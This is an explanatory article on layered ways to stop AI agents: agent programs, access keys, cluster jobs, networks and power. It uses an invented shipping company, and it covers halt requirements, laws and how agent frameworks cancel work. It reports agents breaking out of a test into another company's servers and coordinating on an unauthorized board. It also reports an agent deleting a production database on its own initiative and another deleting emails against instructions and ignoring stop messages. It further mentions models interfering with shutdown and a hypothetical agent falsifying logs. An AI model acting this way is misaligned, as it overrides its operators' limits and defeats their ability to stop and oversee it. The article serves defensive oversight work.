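# Stopping an AI system in layers: agent programs, access keys, cluster jobs, networks and power

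## The five places where an AI system can be stopped

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, acting on other computer systems. It may send mail, change records, write and run code, or pay a bill. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda with input from more than 100 conference participants, describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight". Anyone who runs them therefore needs a way to stop them, which since the summer of 2026 has usually been called a "kill switch". IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators to make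 sure they could always "pull the plug".

An operator can stop an AI system at five places: the program that runs the agent, the keys that let the agent use other services, the jobs that run the model, the network, and the electricity supply. Each of these places is a stop layer, with its own mechanism for applying a halt. A halt, in the strict sense, means that every running instance of the system has stopped computing and acting, and stays stopped until someone authorized restarts it.

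### How a deployed agent runs

By itself, a model only takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the task and a record of the work so far. The model's reply often contains a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an invoice. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is done or something stops the loop. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness is around 20 to 30 lines of code. The harnesses companies use in practice are much longer, but the loop at the center is about that size.

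Most useful tools require the scaffold to present a credential, which is a key, token, certificate or session that lets a program use a service. Agents also use credentials to identify themselves to one another, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together. The guidance also notes that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. A sub-agent runs its own loop, perhaps on another machine.

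The model is a very large file of numbers that has to be held in the memory of specialized chips. A busy service keeps many identical copies loaded and shares the requests among them. Each copy runs as a job on a cluster, which is a group of machines under one scheduling program. If a copy crashes, the scheduler normally starts another, which is usually what everyone wants. The scheduler belongs to the control plane, the set of services through which administrators start, stop and configure machines, jobs, networks and permissions. A network connects the scaffold to the model and the tools, and connects the control plane to all three. The machines are housed in a building that supplies power and cooling.

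The scaffold keeps the record of the work, so if its model becomes unavailable, it can switch to one from another provider and continue the same task. Nguyen compares this to replacing an actor while keeping the same stage and script.

### An invented example

Ostrey, an imaginary shipping company, runs 300 agents that fill in customs forms, chase suppliers and pay port fees. All of them use one model service, which Ostrey runs itself on rented machines, with 25 copies of the model at a data center called Northfield and 15 at another called Quayside. Different companies own the two sites, and both have other tenants. The scaffolds run on ordinary servers at both sites. The model service also supports Ostrey's customer chat and a warehouse search tool, which are separate from the agents.

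Ostrey has a single login system, which issues the agents' tokens. Ostrey's administrators also use it to log in to the servers, the scheduler and the network settings, and the company uses it to access the web portals for sending requests to the two data center companies.

### What each layer stops

Stopping the agent program is the narrowest measure. The team that runs the agents ends the scaffold processes, which breaks the agents' loops and stops their calls to the model. The model continues to serve other users, and any sub-agents the team has overlooked keep running.

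At the access layer, an administrator of the login system or of the service the agent calls can revoke the agent's keys, shutting it out of its tools, its data or the model. The scaffold keeps running, but its requests are refused. Anything else that uses the same keys also loses access, which is one reason the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Access can be cut narrowly or broadly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

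Ending the cluster jobs shuts down the model itself, along with every application that depends on it. Platform engineers do this through the scheduler. The agent programs remain, and may wait or switch to another provider. A company that buys access to a model has no cluster jobs to end, so it has to ask the provider.

A network cut stops traffic but leaves the machines computing. The company's network team or the data center operator can make the cut, which also interrupts anything else that uses the same link. Its effect depends heavily on where it is made. If Ostrey blocks the outside connection at Northfield, the scaffolds and the model copies in the building can still reach each other. Turner reports the NCSC's advice that operators may have to cut the link between the agents and the model, as well as the agents' access to the network.

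Cutting the power stops all computing on the circuit once any backup supply is also off. The people who can do this usually work for the data center. Cutting power to the whole building, rather than to one tenant's racks, also stops the other tenants' work.

At Ostrey the layers compare like this:

| Layer | What stops | What carries on | Who acts | Unrelated work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The loops of the 300 agents | The model; orders already sent | Agent team | Almost none |
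| Access | Use of tools, data or the model | Scaffolds; the model | Login administrators | Little, if no one shares keys |
| Cluster jobs | All 40 copies of the model | Scaffolds | Platform engineers | Customer chat, warehouse search |
| Network | Traffic across the cut | Computing on both sides of it | Network team or data center company | Whatever shares the link |
| Power | Every machine on the circuit | The other site | Data center companies | Up to all tenants of a building |

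Measures further down the table generally cause more collateral damage, and people are more reluctant to use them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges similar measures as a ladder of six rungs, from detection at the bottom to disconnection from the electrical grid at the top, which it describes as the least precise and costliest. The paper covers what US authorities could do if a company would not or could not act, so a ladder makes sense because each rung matters once the ones before it have failed. An operator such as Ostrey can use several measures at once, such as revoking keys and ending jobs in the same minute, and probably should if an agent is doing harm quickly.

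A sixth place to stop an AI system may one day exist inside the chip. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a chip that operates only while it receives a keep-alive signal: "Every minute, some message must come in". Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports this as a possibility. According to Axios, versions of such chips exist, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed something similar in 2024, thinks today's designs would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

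### Pausing, isolating and halting

People use "shut down" for three different conditions, and a claim about one of them can easily pass for a claim about another.

Pausing an agent stops its work in a way that lets it resume later. The scaffold makes no further calls but keeps its record and its place in the task. Pausing suits an alarm that may be false, because a mistaken pause delays the work by only a few minutes. However, the model continues to serve other users, and a single command can restart the agent.

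Isolating a system separates it from the things it could affect, but its computing can continue. If a connection were blocked at Northfield, Ostrey's agents could keep calling the model and writing files, and any queued messages might go out as soon as someone restored the connection. Isolation can still be the right choice when investigators want to see what the agents were doing, or when an abrupt stop would itself cause damage.

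Halting is more demanding in two ways. First, it must cover every instance. If Ostrey's engineers end the 25 model copies at Northfield but forget the 15 at Quayside, the service keeps running, only slower. Second, it must last. If they end all 40 copies and the scheduler, as designed, loads 40 new ones a minute later, the result is a short outage. The halt must also cover the right system. If Ostrey ends all 300 scaffolds and their sub-agents, it has halted its agents, but the model can still be answering customers. Whether Ostrey needs to halt the agents or the model depends on where the danger comes from.

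Even a complete halt does not undo what an AI system has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is pending or has gone through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes more generally between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. Some tasks also cannot be stopped safely until another system takes over, and Song and colleagues mention driving as an example.

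### Is there a plug to pull?

Public argument about kill switches has mostly been about whether stopping an AI system is hard. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch for a building or data center "could be trivially easy", since it would only have to cut the power or the internet connection. He told Hall much the same: "You literally unplug a cable."

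Others find this too simple. Axios writes that really strong AI systems run across multiple computers and "There's no single plug to pull." Nitzberg says one big switch can turn off all the machines in a factory, but for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. He thinks these actions are useless to a company that has not settled its policies in advance. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, also expects no single switch, but she sees "different layers" where emergency shutdowns can go.

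Much of this disagreement is about scale. Vermeer calls a worldwide cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do", and Nguyen's remark that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee success is about a harness that might be anywhere. Vermeer is largely right about operators with known machines. But for Ostrey, even a local shutdown involves two buildings that it doesn't own. It has to know which racks to shut down, reach two companies and get both to act. Each step is easy, but any of them could go wrong when the shutdown is needed.

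Pulling the plug can still fail for two reasons. Colgan and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. The company may also be unwilling to do it. Vermeer points out that cutting off a data center stops all the work in it, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers, and that a firm that loses nothing by failing to use the switch may rationally never use it.

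### When are five layers worth more than one?

Suppose Ostrey's managers tell an insurer that they can stop their agents in five independent ways. The claim that these ways are independent needs checking, and the example of a bicycle shows why.

A bicycle with a single rim brake fails to stop if the cable snaps. Adding a rim brake on the other wheel gives redundancy, which is having more than one way to achieve the same result. If one cable snaps, the other brake still works. However, rain wets both rims and weakens both brakes together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail from one shared cause. Replacing the rear rim brake with one inside the hub, which the rider works by pedaling backwards, reduces this risk because wet rims do not affect it. The hub brake fails if the chain comes off, but the front rim brake still works. This is diversity, meaning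 redundancy whose parts differ in design, supplier, staff or physical principle, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. Diverse safeguards can still share a weakness. Both brakes are nearly useless on ice, for example, because both work through the tire.

All five of Ostrey's layers depend on its login system. If that system goes down, or someone hostile gains control of it, the administrators cannot revoke tokens, get into the servers to end the scaffolds, get into the scheduler to end the jobs, or change the network settings. They also lose their usual way of requesting a power cut. The breakers at Northfield and Quayside need no password from Ostrey, but Ostrey sends its requests to both sites through portals that use the same login. A telephone number, and a way for the person who answers to check who is calling, would restore the power layer for very little money.

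Sienicki and Sienicki argue that safeguards that look distinct can fail together when they all depend on a single network, institution or source of information, so tracing what each one depends on is more informative than counting them. Their analysis is conceptual, concerns much larger disasters and includes no failure data, but the reasoning applies directly to stopping an AI system. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of five layers gives a tiny probability that all five fail, but that figure is correct only if the layers fail independently. Five layers are better than one when whatever disables the first leaves another that the operator can still reach and that works soon enough to matter.

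Good switches can also share a weakness, because they can all depend on someone noticing a problem first. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and all five layers belong to the last step. In an illustrative case that Colgan and colleagues construct, an agent gives its operator falsified logs for several weeks, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The firm would have no reason to halt the agent, even if it had five excellent and entirely separate ways to do so.

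## Setting the requirement: what must stop, how fast and how surely

Ostrey's insurer can do little with a promise that the company can always stop its agents. It needs a requirement specific enough for Ostrey to fail. That means settling the reach of the halt (what has to stop), the time it may take, and its certainty, or how rarely an attempt may fail. Ostrey's requirement might read:

> Ostrey can halt all its agents at both data centers, their sub-agents, and any scheduled task that starts new ones. It can do this at any hour, within 60 minutes of the first detectable sign of trouble. At most one attempt in 100 may fail.

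Ostrey should be able to explain where the 60 minutes and the one in 100 came from. Both depend on how much damage the agents could do.

### Reach: what has to stop

Ostrey's list begins with 300 scaffolds and 40 copies of the model, and it soon grows. Some agents have started sub-agents on other machines. A scheduled task starts another batch of agents at two every morning. A developer is running a test version under her own account, and an engineer could load another copy from the model file on the backup disks. Companies that train their own models also have to list their checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training, because each one can be run. Companies that sell access to a model have to add whatever their customers have built on it.

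Agents start and finish all the time, so a list of individual instances is soon out of date. It is better to list kinds of work and have a way to stop everything of one kind. OpenAI began building tools for this after its agents broke out in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the tools would find and halt evaluations across the whole organization by workload, agent type or task. A responder could then stop every agent on a given test without knowing how many there were.

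An operator also has to decide which parts of a service it wants to be able to stop separately. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes, far too little time to build a way to tell users apart.

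The original operator cannot stop some copies of a model. Anyone with the model's weights, which are the numbers in the model file, and enough suitable chips can run it. If a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, whoever runs the copy has their own scaffold, keys, cluster, network and power. The original operator's stop layers control none of these, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent gets code running on somebody else's machines. OpenAI's agents did this on 41 Hugging Face servers in July, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

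A halting requirement should list these exclusions. If Ostrey's model is openly released, Ostrey can claim to halt only its own 40 copies. A developer that has never released its weights can claim to halt every copy, as long as none has left its control. That claim therefore depends partly on the developer's security against theft.

### Time: adding up the stages

Time to halt runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to a confirmed halt. It has five parts:

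time to halt = detection + decision + transmission + execution + confirmation

The clock starts at the first sign that someone could have noticed, even if nobody did. If it started at the alarm, a company with a slow monitor would look as fast as one with a fast monitor.

Ostrey has to compare this sum with the time in which serious harm could occur. Suppose its bank lets the agents pay out at most $10,000 a minute between them, and the managers regard a loss of $600,000 as serious. If every payment went astray, the loss would become serious after 60 minutes. Ostrey's own estimates look like this:

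| Stage | What happens | Weekday | Sunday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring flags the odd payments | 10 min | 10 min |
| Decision | Someone judges the alarm and orders a halt | 15 min | 45 min |
| Transmission | The order reaches whoever can carry it out | 2 min | 10 min |
| Execution | The scaffolds end | 3 min | 3 min |
| Confirmation | Someone checks that nothing is still running | 10 min | 10 min |
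| Total | | 40 min | 78 min |

Ostrey meets its requirement with 20 minutes to spare on a weekday but misses it by 18 minutes on a Sunday night. Faster software would hardly help, since ending the scaffolds takes only three minutes in either case. Letting the night engineer order a halt without first reaching a manager might save half an hour. Ostrey could also ask the bank to halve the payment limit at night, which would give it two hours.

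Confirming that every agent has stopped does not slow the loss, but the time it takes belongs in the total because finding a forgotten agent is only useful if there is still time to stop it.

### Thirty minutes and nine seconds

OpenAI set itself explicit response times after the July incident and announced them on August 18, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Automated monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of the page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

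Under this rule, responders pause when in doubt and don't have to prove that something is wrong. That limits the decision stage, which ruined Ostrey's Sunday night. The limits on the other stages are less firm. The first 30 minutes is a goal, and it doesn't include any time before the monitors notice the activity. A pause also falls short of a halt, and OpenAI gives no figure for how long a pause takes to reach every agent or how long checking this takes.

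In the July incident, stopping the agents within an hour would probably have been fast enough. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also explains that the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. Fortune also cites research by Anthropic and others that found a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real aims.

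A stop that takes an hour is no use against some mistakes. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of the company's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and decided on its own to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and it also erased the backups stored in that volume. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

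Even an instant stop might have come too late, because the deletion was already running on another company's machines and ending the agent would not have interrupted it. More time before the deletion became final would have helped PocketOS more than a faster stop. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database and has since changed how deletions work. When a program requests a deletion, Railway now waits 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Railway's web dashboard already had this delay.

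Some agent actions must be stopped quickly, and others cannot be undone at all. For example, a secret that an agent posts in public is exposed immediately. Ostrey therefore has to ask how soon each thing its agents can do could cause serious harm. People can decide whether to halt an agent if harm would take hours, but a program probably has to decide if it would take minutes. OpenAI is working on a mechanism that ends evaluations if the staff it pages do not respond, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Automating the decision is likely to cause more spurious halts, meaning halts triggered when none was needed. If harm could occur within seconds, Ostrey needs a delay, a spending limit or a person's approval before the action, rather than a halt.

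### Certainty: how often a halt may fail

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a stop layer doesn't work when it is called on. The measure suits equipment that sits idle for months and then has to work the first time. When it is applied to a whole halt, late and partial halts must count as failures, so the halt fails if Ostrey ends only 299 of the 300 agents or takes 78 minutes to end them all.

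The target follows from how often Ostrey expects to need a halt and how often it can tolerate the consequences of a failed one:

probability of failure on demand = tolerable failures per year ÷ demands per year

Suppose Ostrey expects to need a halt twice a year and assumes that every failure to halt would lead to a serious loss. Its managers would accept one such loss in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. Dividing 0.02 losses a year by two halts a year gives 0.01, which is the requirement's limit of one failure in 100. If a failure could ruin the company, the managers might accept only one every 500 years, and the target would become one in 1,000. If Ostrey had ten times as many agents and needed ten times as many halts, it would also need a target of one in 1,000 to keep the risk the same.

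The number of demands is usually the least certain figure in this calculation. A company that has run agents for a year without needing to halt them still knows very little about how often it will need to, so it should estimate high.

The probability that a stop works also has to include the chance that someone triggers it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez gives no indication that the button was faulty.

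Perez also used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. The models labelled roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained as having no stop. This is not a failure rate, since in many cases nobody may have tried to stop the harm, and incidents stopped early are less likely to reach the news. Still, inaction looks like a common way for a stop to fail. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical ability to carry it out, while for informational, economic and societal harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional.

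All these calculations assume that failures happen by chance. Perez points out that a sufficiently capable system could act strategically against attempts to interrupt it. The chance of failure would then depend on the system's capabilities and goals, and drills with well-behaved agents would underestimate it. Ostrey has to decide which version of the system its figures describe before it tests a layer or combines the figures for several.

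### Which configuration to plan for

A company can meet its requirement for the product it sells and miss it badly for a model in its own research lab. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task. It found that the production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any task) can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. Its technical report gives what looks like the same result as a fall to less than one percent of the baseline, and calls the experiments preliminary. The scaffold is ChatGPT's in one account and that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the other.

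With a factor that large, a clean test of the product is almost no evidence about the research model. Suppose a tester runs the product 1,000 times and sees no attempt to break into anything. The true rate could easily be one in 2,000. If the bare research model were 100 times worse, it would make an attempt in one run out of 20. The factor of 100 comes from a single cybersecurity evaluation, so it isn't a reliable general conversion rate, but it is clear enough that product tests underestimate the research model's rate.

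The July agents were harder to control than a product test would have suggested, partly because OpenAI had left out safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. These included the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The other protections were therefore weakest when a halt was most likely to matter.

The agents' runs were also very long. OpenAI found that the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join an improvised message board that agents were using without permission. Difficult tasks also made this more likely. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A short trial with solvable tasks would have missed most of this activity.

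Cooperation made the agents more capable and less predictable. They had separate tasks but pooled their discoveries and computing power. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and held back. Then another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Testing the first agent alone would have shown its doubts but not how it acted after the other agent's message.

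Training can also change a model after its operator has tested the halt. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings out of bounds more often as one of the training runs that contributed to the research model progressed. The result of a halt test on an early checkpoint may therefore not hold for a later one. The same is true of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often by a customer. If Ostrey fine-tunes its model on a year of customs records, it should reconsider its figures.

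The requirement should therefore cover the weakest safeguards, the longest runs, the largest group of cooperating agents and the latest training that the operator permits anywhere. An operator can make this easier by permitting less. If no Ostrey agent may run for more than an hour, the company need not plan for a week-long run, as long as something enforces the limit. OpenAI has moved towards setting rules by capability. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

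### What laws and official advice require

Public authorities have mostly asked for the ability to stop an AI system without specifying how fast or reliable the stop must be. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

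The EU AI Act is law, but its duties take effect in stages. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a company that uses agents for ordinary office work may fall outside it. For the systems it does cover, people must be able to interrupt operation with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit or failure rate, and it does not require one means of stopping to be independent of another. Perez objects that requirements of this kind rarely settle who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The reference to a safe state is still useful for tasks, such as driving, that cannot stop abruptly.

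The main U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", in the words of Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

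The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after a covered incident, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* adds that developers would have to preserve forensic records, one of the things Perez finds missing elsewhere.

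Broadband Breakfast reports that the department would have 90 days to write rules and companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but it gives no deadline for the shutdown itself. Any time limit, failure rate or independence requirement would most naturally appear in those rules. Because the department would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before giving an order, its power could only serve as a backup to a company's own halt where harm takes an hour.

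The bill also leaves out cases like the July breach at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. A developer could comply fully for its products and still have no tested way to halt its research models.

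American states have gone no further in setting numbers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. In Oregon, MeriTalk reports, Governor Tina Kotek ordered new safeguards for the state's purchases of AI on September 23, 2026, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. If the order leads to contract terms, figures like Ostrey's would fit well there, since a buyer can refuse a supplier that does not meet them.

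The UK's NCSC comes closest to addressing all three parts, although its August 2026 advice is not binding and the agency plans to replace it with formal guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that organizations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately and should name who is responsible for an agent's operation. "Immediately" is too vague to test, but naming a person can shorten the decision stage considerably. The agency also recommends separating the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible, which is the closest any of these texts comes to an independence rule. At Ostrey, this would put the scaffolds and the model on separate systems, but all of them would still depend on the same login.

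## Interrupting the agent program

Ostrey's estimates allow three minutes to end its 300 scaffolds once the order reaches the agent team. Whether that is realistic depends on what each agent is doing when the order arrives and how the team ends it.

### Where an interrupt can take effect

An interrupt can take effect at four points in the scaffold's loop of model calls and tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes this loop step by step.

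The scaffold can stop cleanly before a model call by not making the call, because the last tool has returned its result and the record is complete.

While the model is writing its reply, the scaffold can drop the connection and discard what has arrived. If the scaffold waits for the whole reply before running tools, this reply has not yet changed anything outside the system. The model may keep writing, however. *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, mentions a complaint that one programming library can stop reading a reply but cannot abort the request, so the model keeps generating text and the customer keeps paying for it. In that case the system is still computing, although the bill is the only effect on Ostrey's bank balance.

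The most valuable time to check for a stop order is just before a tool call, when the scaffold has received the model's requested action but hasn't carried it out. Suppose an Ostrey agent spends 20 seconds on a model call, and the reply contains requests for five payments that take 10 seconds each. If the scaffold checks for a stop order only before each model call, an order that arrives just after the check has no effect for 70 seconds, and all five payments go out. If it also checks before every tool call, the longest wait is 20 seconds, and at most one payment, the one already in progress, goes out after the order arrives.

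During a tool call, the scaffold can stop waiting for the tool but often cannot stop the tool itself, which may be running in another process or at another company. The PocketOS deletion was past the point where the scaffold could stop it. If the scaffold stops waiting, nobody receives the result, so Ostrey would have to ask its bank whether a port fee had gone through.

### Asking, setting a flag, killing the process

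The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message that says "stop". The scaffold adds the message to the record, and the model receives it at the next call. Whether the agent stops then depends on the model's response. In OpenAI's service for hosted agents, a message sent while the agent is working "steers" the work, and a different event cancels it. Typing "stop" into a chat window may therefore steer the work without cancelling it.

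Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had this problem in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote on X, and she had to run to the Mac mini (post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* and PC Gamer). According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly told the agent to stop and finally terminated it from the Mac mini hosting it.

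TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but according to the database entry, it only attempted to delete them. Yue's post describes the deletion as under way, which fits TechBriefly's account better.

The database entry also says this happened because the agent lost the instruction to wait during context compaction, in which a scaffold shortens a long record to fit the model's input. An instruction that exists only in the record can be lost this way. A rule in the scaffold, such as refusing every deletion that the user hasn't approved, would have survived. It is less clear why her later messages failed. They may have sat in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have read them and carried on. In both cases she needed a way to stop the agent that did not go through the model, and the only one she had was in another room. At Ostrey, the time spent getting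 to the machine would count as transmission.

Some proposed kill switches also work through what the model reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark for testing text that a website owner could put on a page to make a malicious agent halt. The tests ensured that every agent that reached the page saw the text, so the results are a best case. Even so, halting was probabilistic and depended heavily on the model, and every text tested also affected harmless agents. Such a switch may be all that a website owner has, but for an operator it isn't a stop layer independent of the model, because it works only if the model complies. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models had interfered with shutdown in its tests.

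A flag avoids this dependence. It is a stored value, such as "run" or "stop", that the scaffold reads at fixed points in the loop. When the value is "stop", the scaffold makes no more calls, even if the model would have continued. But the scaffold has to be working properly. If it is waiting for a tool that never responds, it never reaches the next check, so every tool call needs a time limit. An agent that can write files on the machine where its scaffold runs might also damage the scaffold's code, accidentally or deliberately, so the operator should keep that code where the agent can't change it.

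The operating system can kill the agent's process at any point in the loop, without cooperation from the model or the scaffold. Linux has a mild signal that asks a program to finish, which the program can use to save its work or can ignore, and a stronger one that it cannot ignore. However, commands that the agent launched can keep running after the scaffold is killed. Running each agent in its own container, a sealed-off group of processes, solves this problem because stopping the container ends everything inside it. Whoever kills the process needs access to the machine, either through the account that runs the scaffold or as an administrator, and the agent must not control the operating system. Killing the process leaves the agent's access keys valid, and some services restart a program that dies.

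Ostrey should set the flag first and then kill whatever is still running about 30 seconds later. The flag lets most agents stop at a tidy point, and the kill stops those that are stuck. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a similar escalation in Eino, a framework for building agents. The program waits for a safe point and, if none comes within a set time, cancels immediately.

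### What "cancel" leaves behind

A company that builds agents on somebody else's framework gets ready-made stop commands with it. Their names are alike, but their effects differ, as Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference* and the guides from OpenAI and LangChain, which makes tools for building and running agents, make clear:

| Command | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: interrupt | The current turn | Messages in the queue, which run next |
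| Anthropic: close | The whole agent process | Effects on other systems |
| OpenAI: cancel | The current turn | The session and its saved work |
| LangChain: interrupt | The run | Its record and saved states |
| LangChain: rollback | The run | Neither its record nor its saved states |

A turn is one cycle of work, usually in response to one message. After an engineer interrupts a turn, Claude Code, the Anthropic program that runs the agent, normally moves on to any waiting messages, which can include triggers from scheduled tasks. The agent may therefore start working again after a single interrupt. The interrupt command returns a list of waiting messages, but Anthropic warns that more work may run even if the list is empty, because it leaves out messages to sub-agents and messages without an identifier. Programs that use Claude Code's control protocol directly can cancel the waiting messages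 in the same request as the interrupt, but the standard interrupt command does not.

Anthropic notes that messages the interrupted task had already produced stay in the stream, so text that appears after an interrupt does not prove that the agent is still working.

#### Sub-agents and background work

By default, an agent with delegation enabled on OpenAI's hosted service can run up to six sub-agents at once. They share its files and inherit the credentials for many of its tools. The main agent has a tool for interrupting them, but the model decides whether to use it. OpenAI's guides do not make clear whether cancelling the main agent's turn also ends its sub-agents' turns. Each sub-agent's turn has its own outcome, which an operator can check. OpenAI's sample code for following a session stops listening once the main agent's turn has been cancelled, so an operator who copied it unchanged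 could miss a sub-agent that kept running.

According to Eino's documentation, when an urgent message interrupts an agent at a safe point, the cancellation doesn't automatically reach nested sub-agents, but the immediate cancellation after a timeout does. A team that had tested only immediate cancellation could wrongly assume that cancellation at a safe point also reaches sub-agents.

Claude Code can also run commands and sub-agents in the background while the main agent does something else, including ones that have already started. A separate command stops one background task by its identifier. According to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Claude Code cleans up background tasks when it exits. A forced kill may not give it time to do so, which is another reason to use a container.

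#### Tool calls and saved state

An operator can take away an agent's tools during a call. If the tools run inside the operator's own application, Anthropic's software immediately gives the model an error for each unfinished call. The tool's code may still be running, so an error in the record doesn't prove that the action, such as a payment, failed.

The choice between LangChain's two commands matters most after the stop. Interrupt, the default, keeps the record of the run and its checkpoints (saved states of the agent's work). Rollback deletes both and returns the conversation to where it was before the run. It would not reverse the port fees, and Ostrey would lose its best evidence of which fees were paid. Rollback suits a customer who has abandoned a request, but it is a bad choice in an incident.

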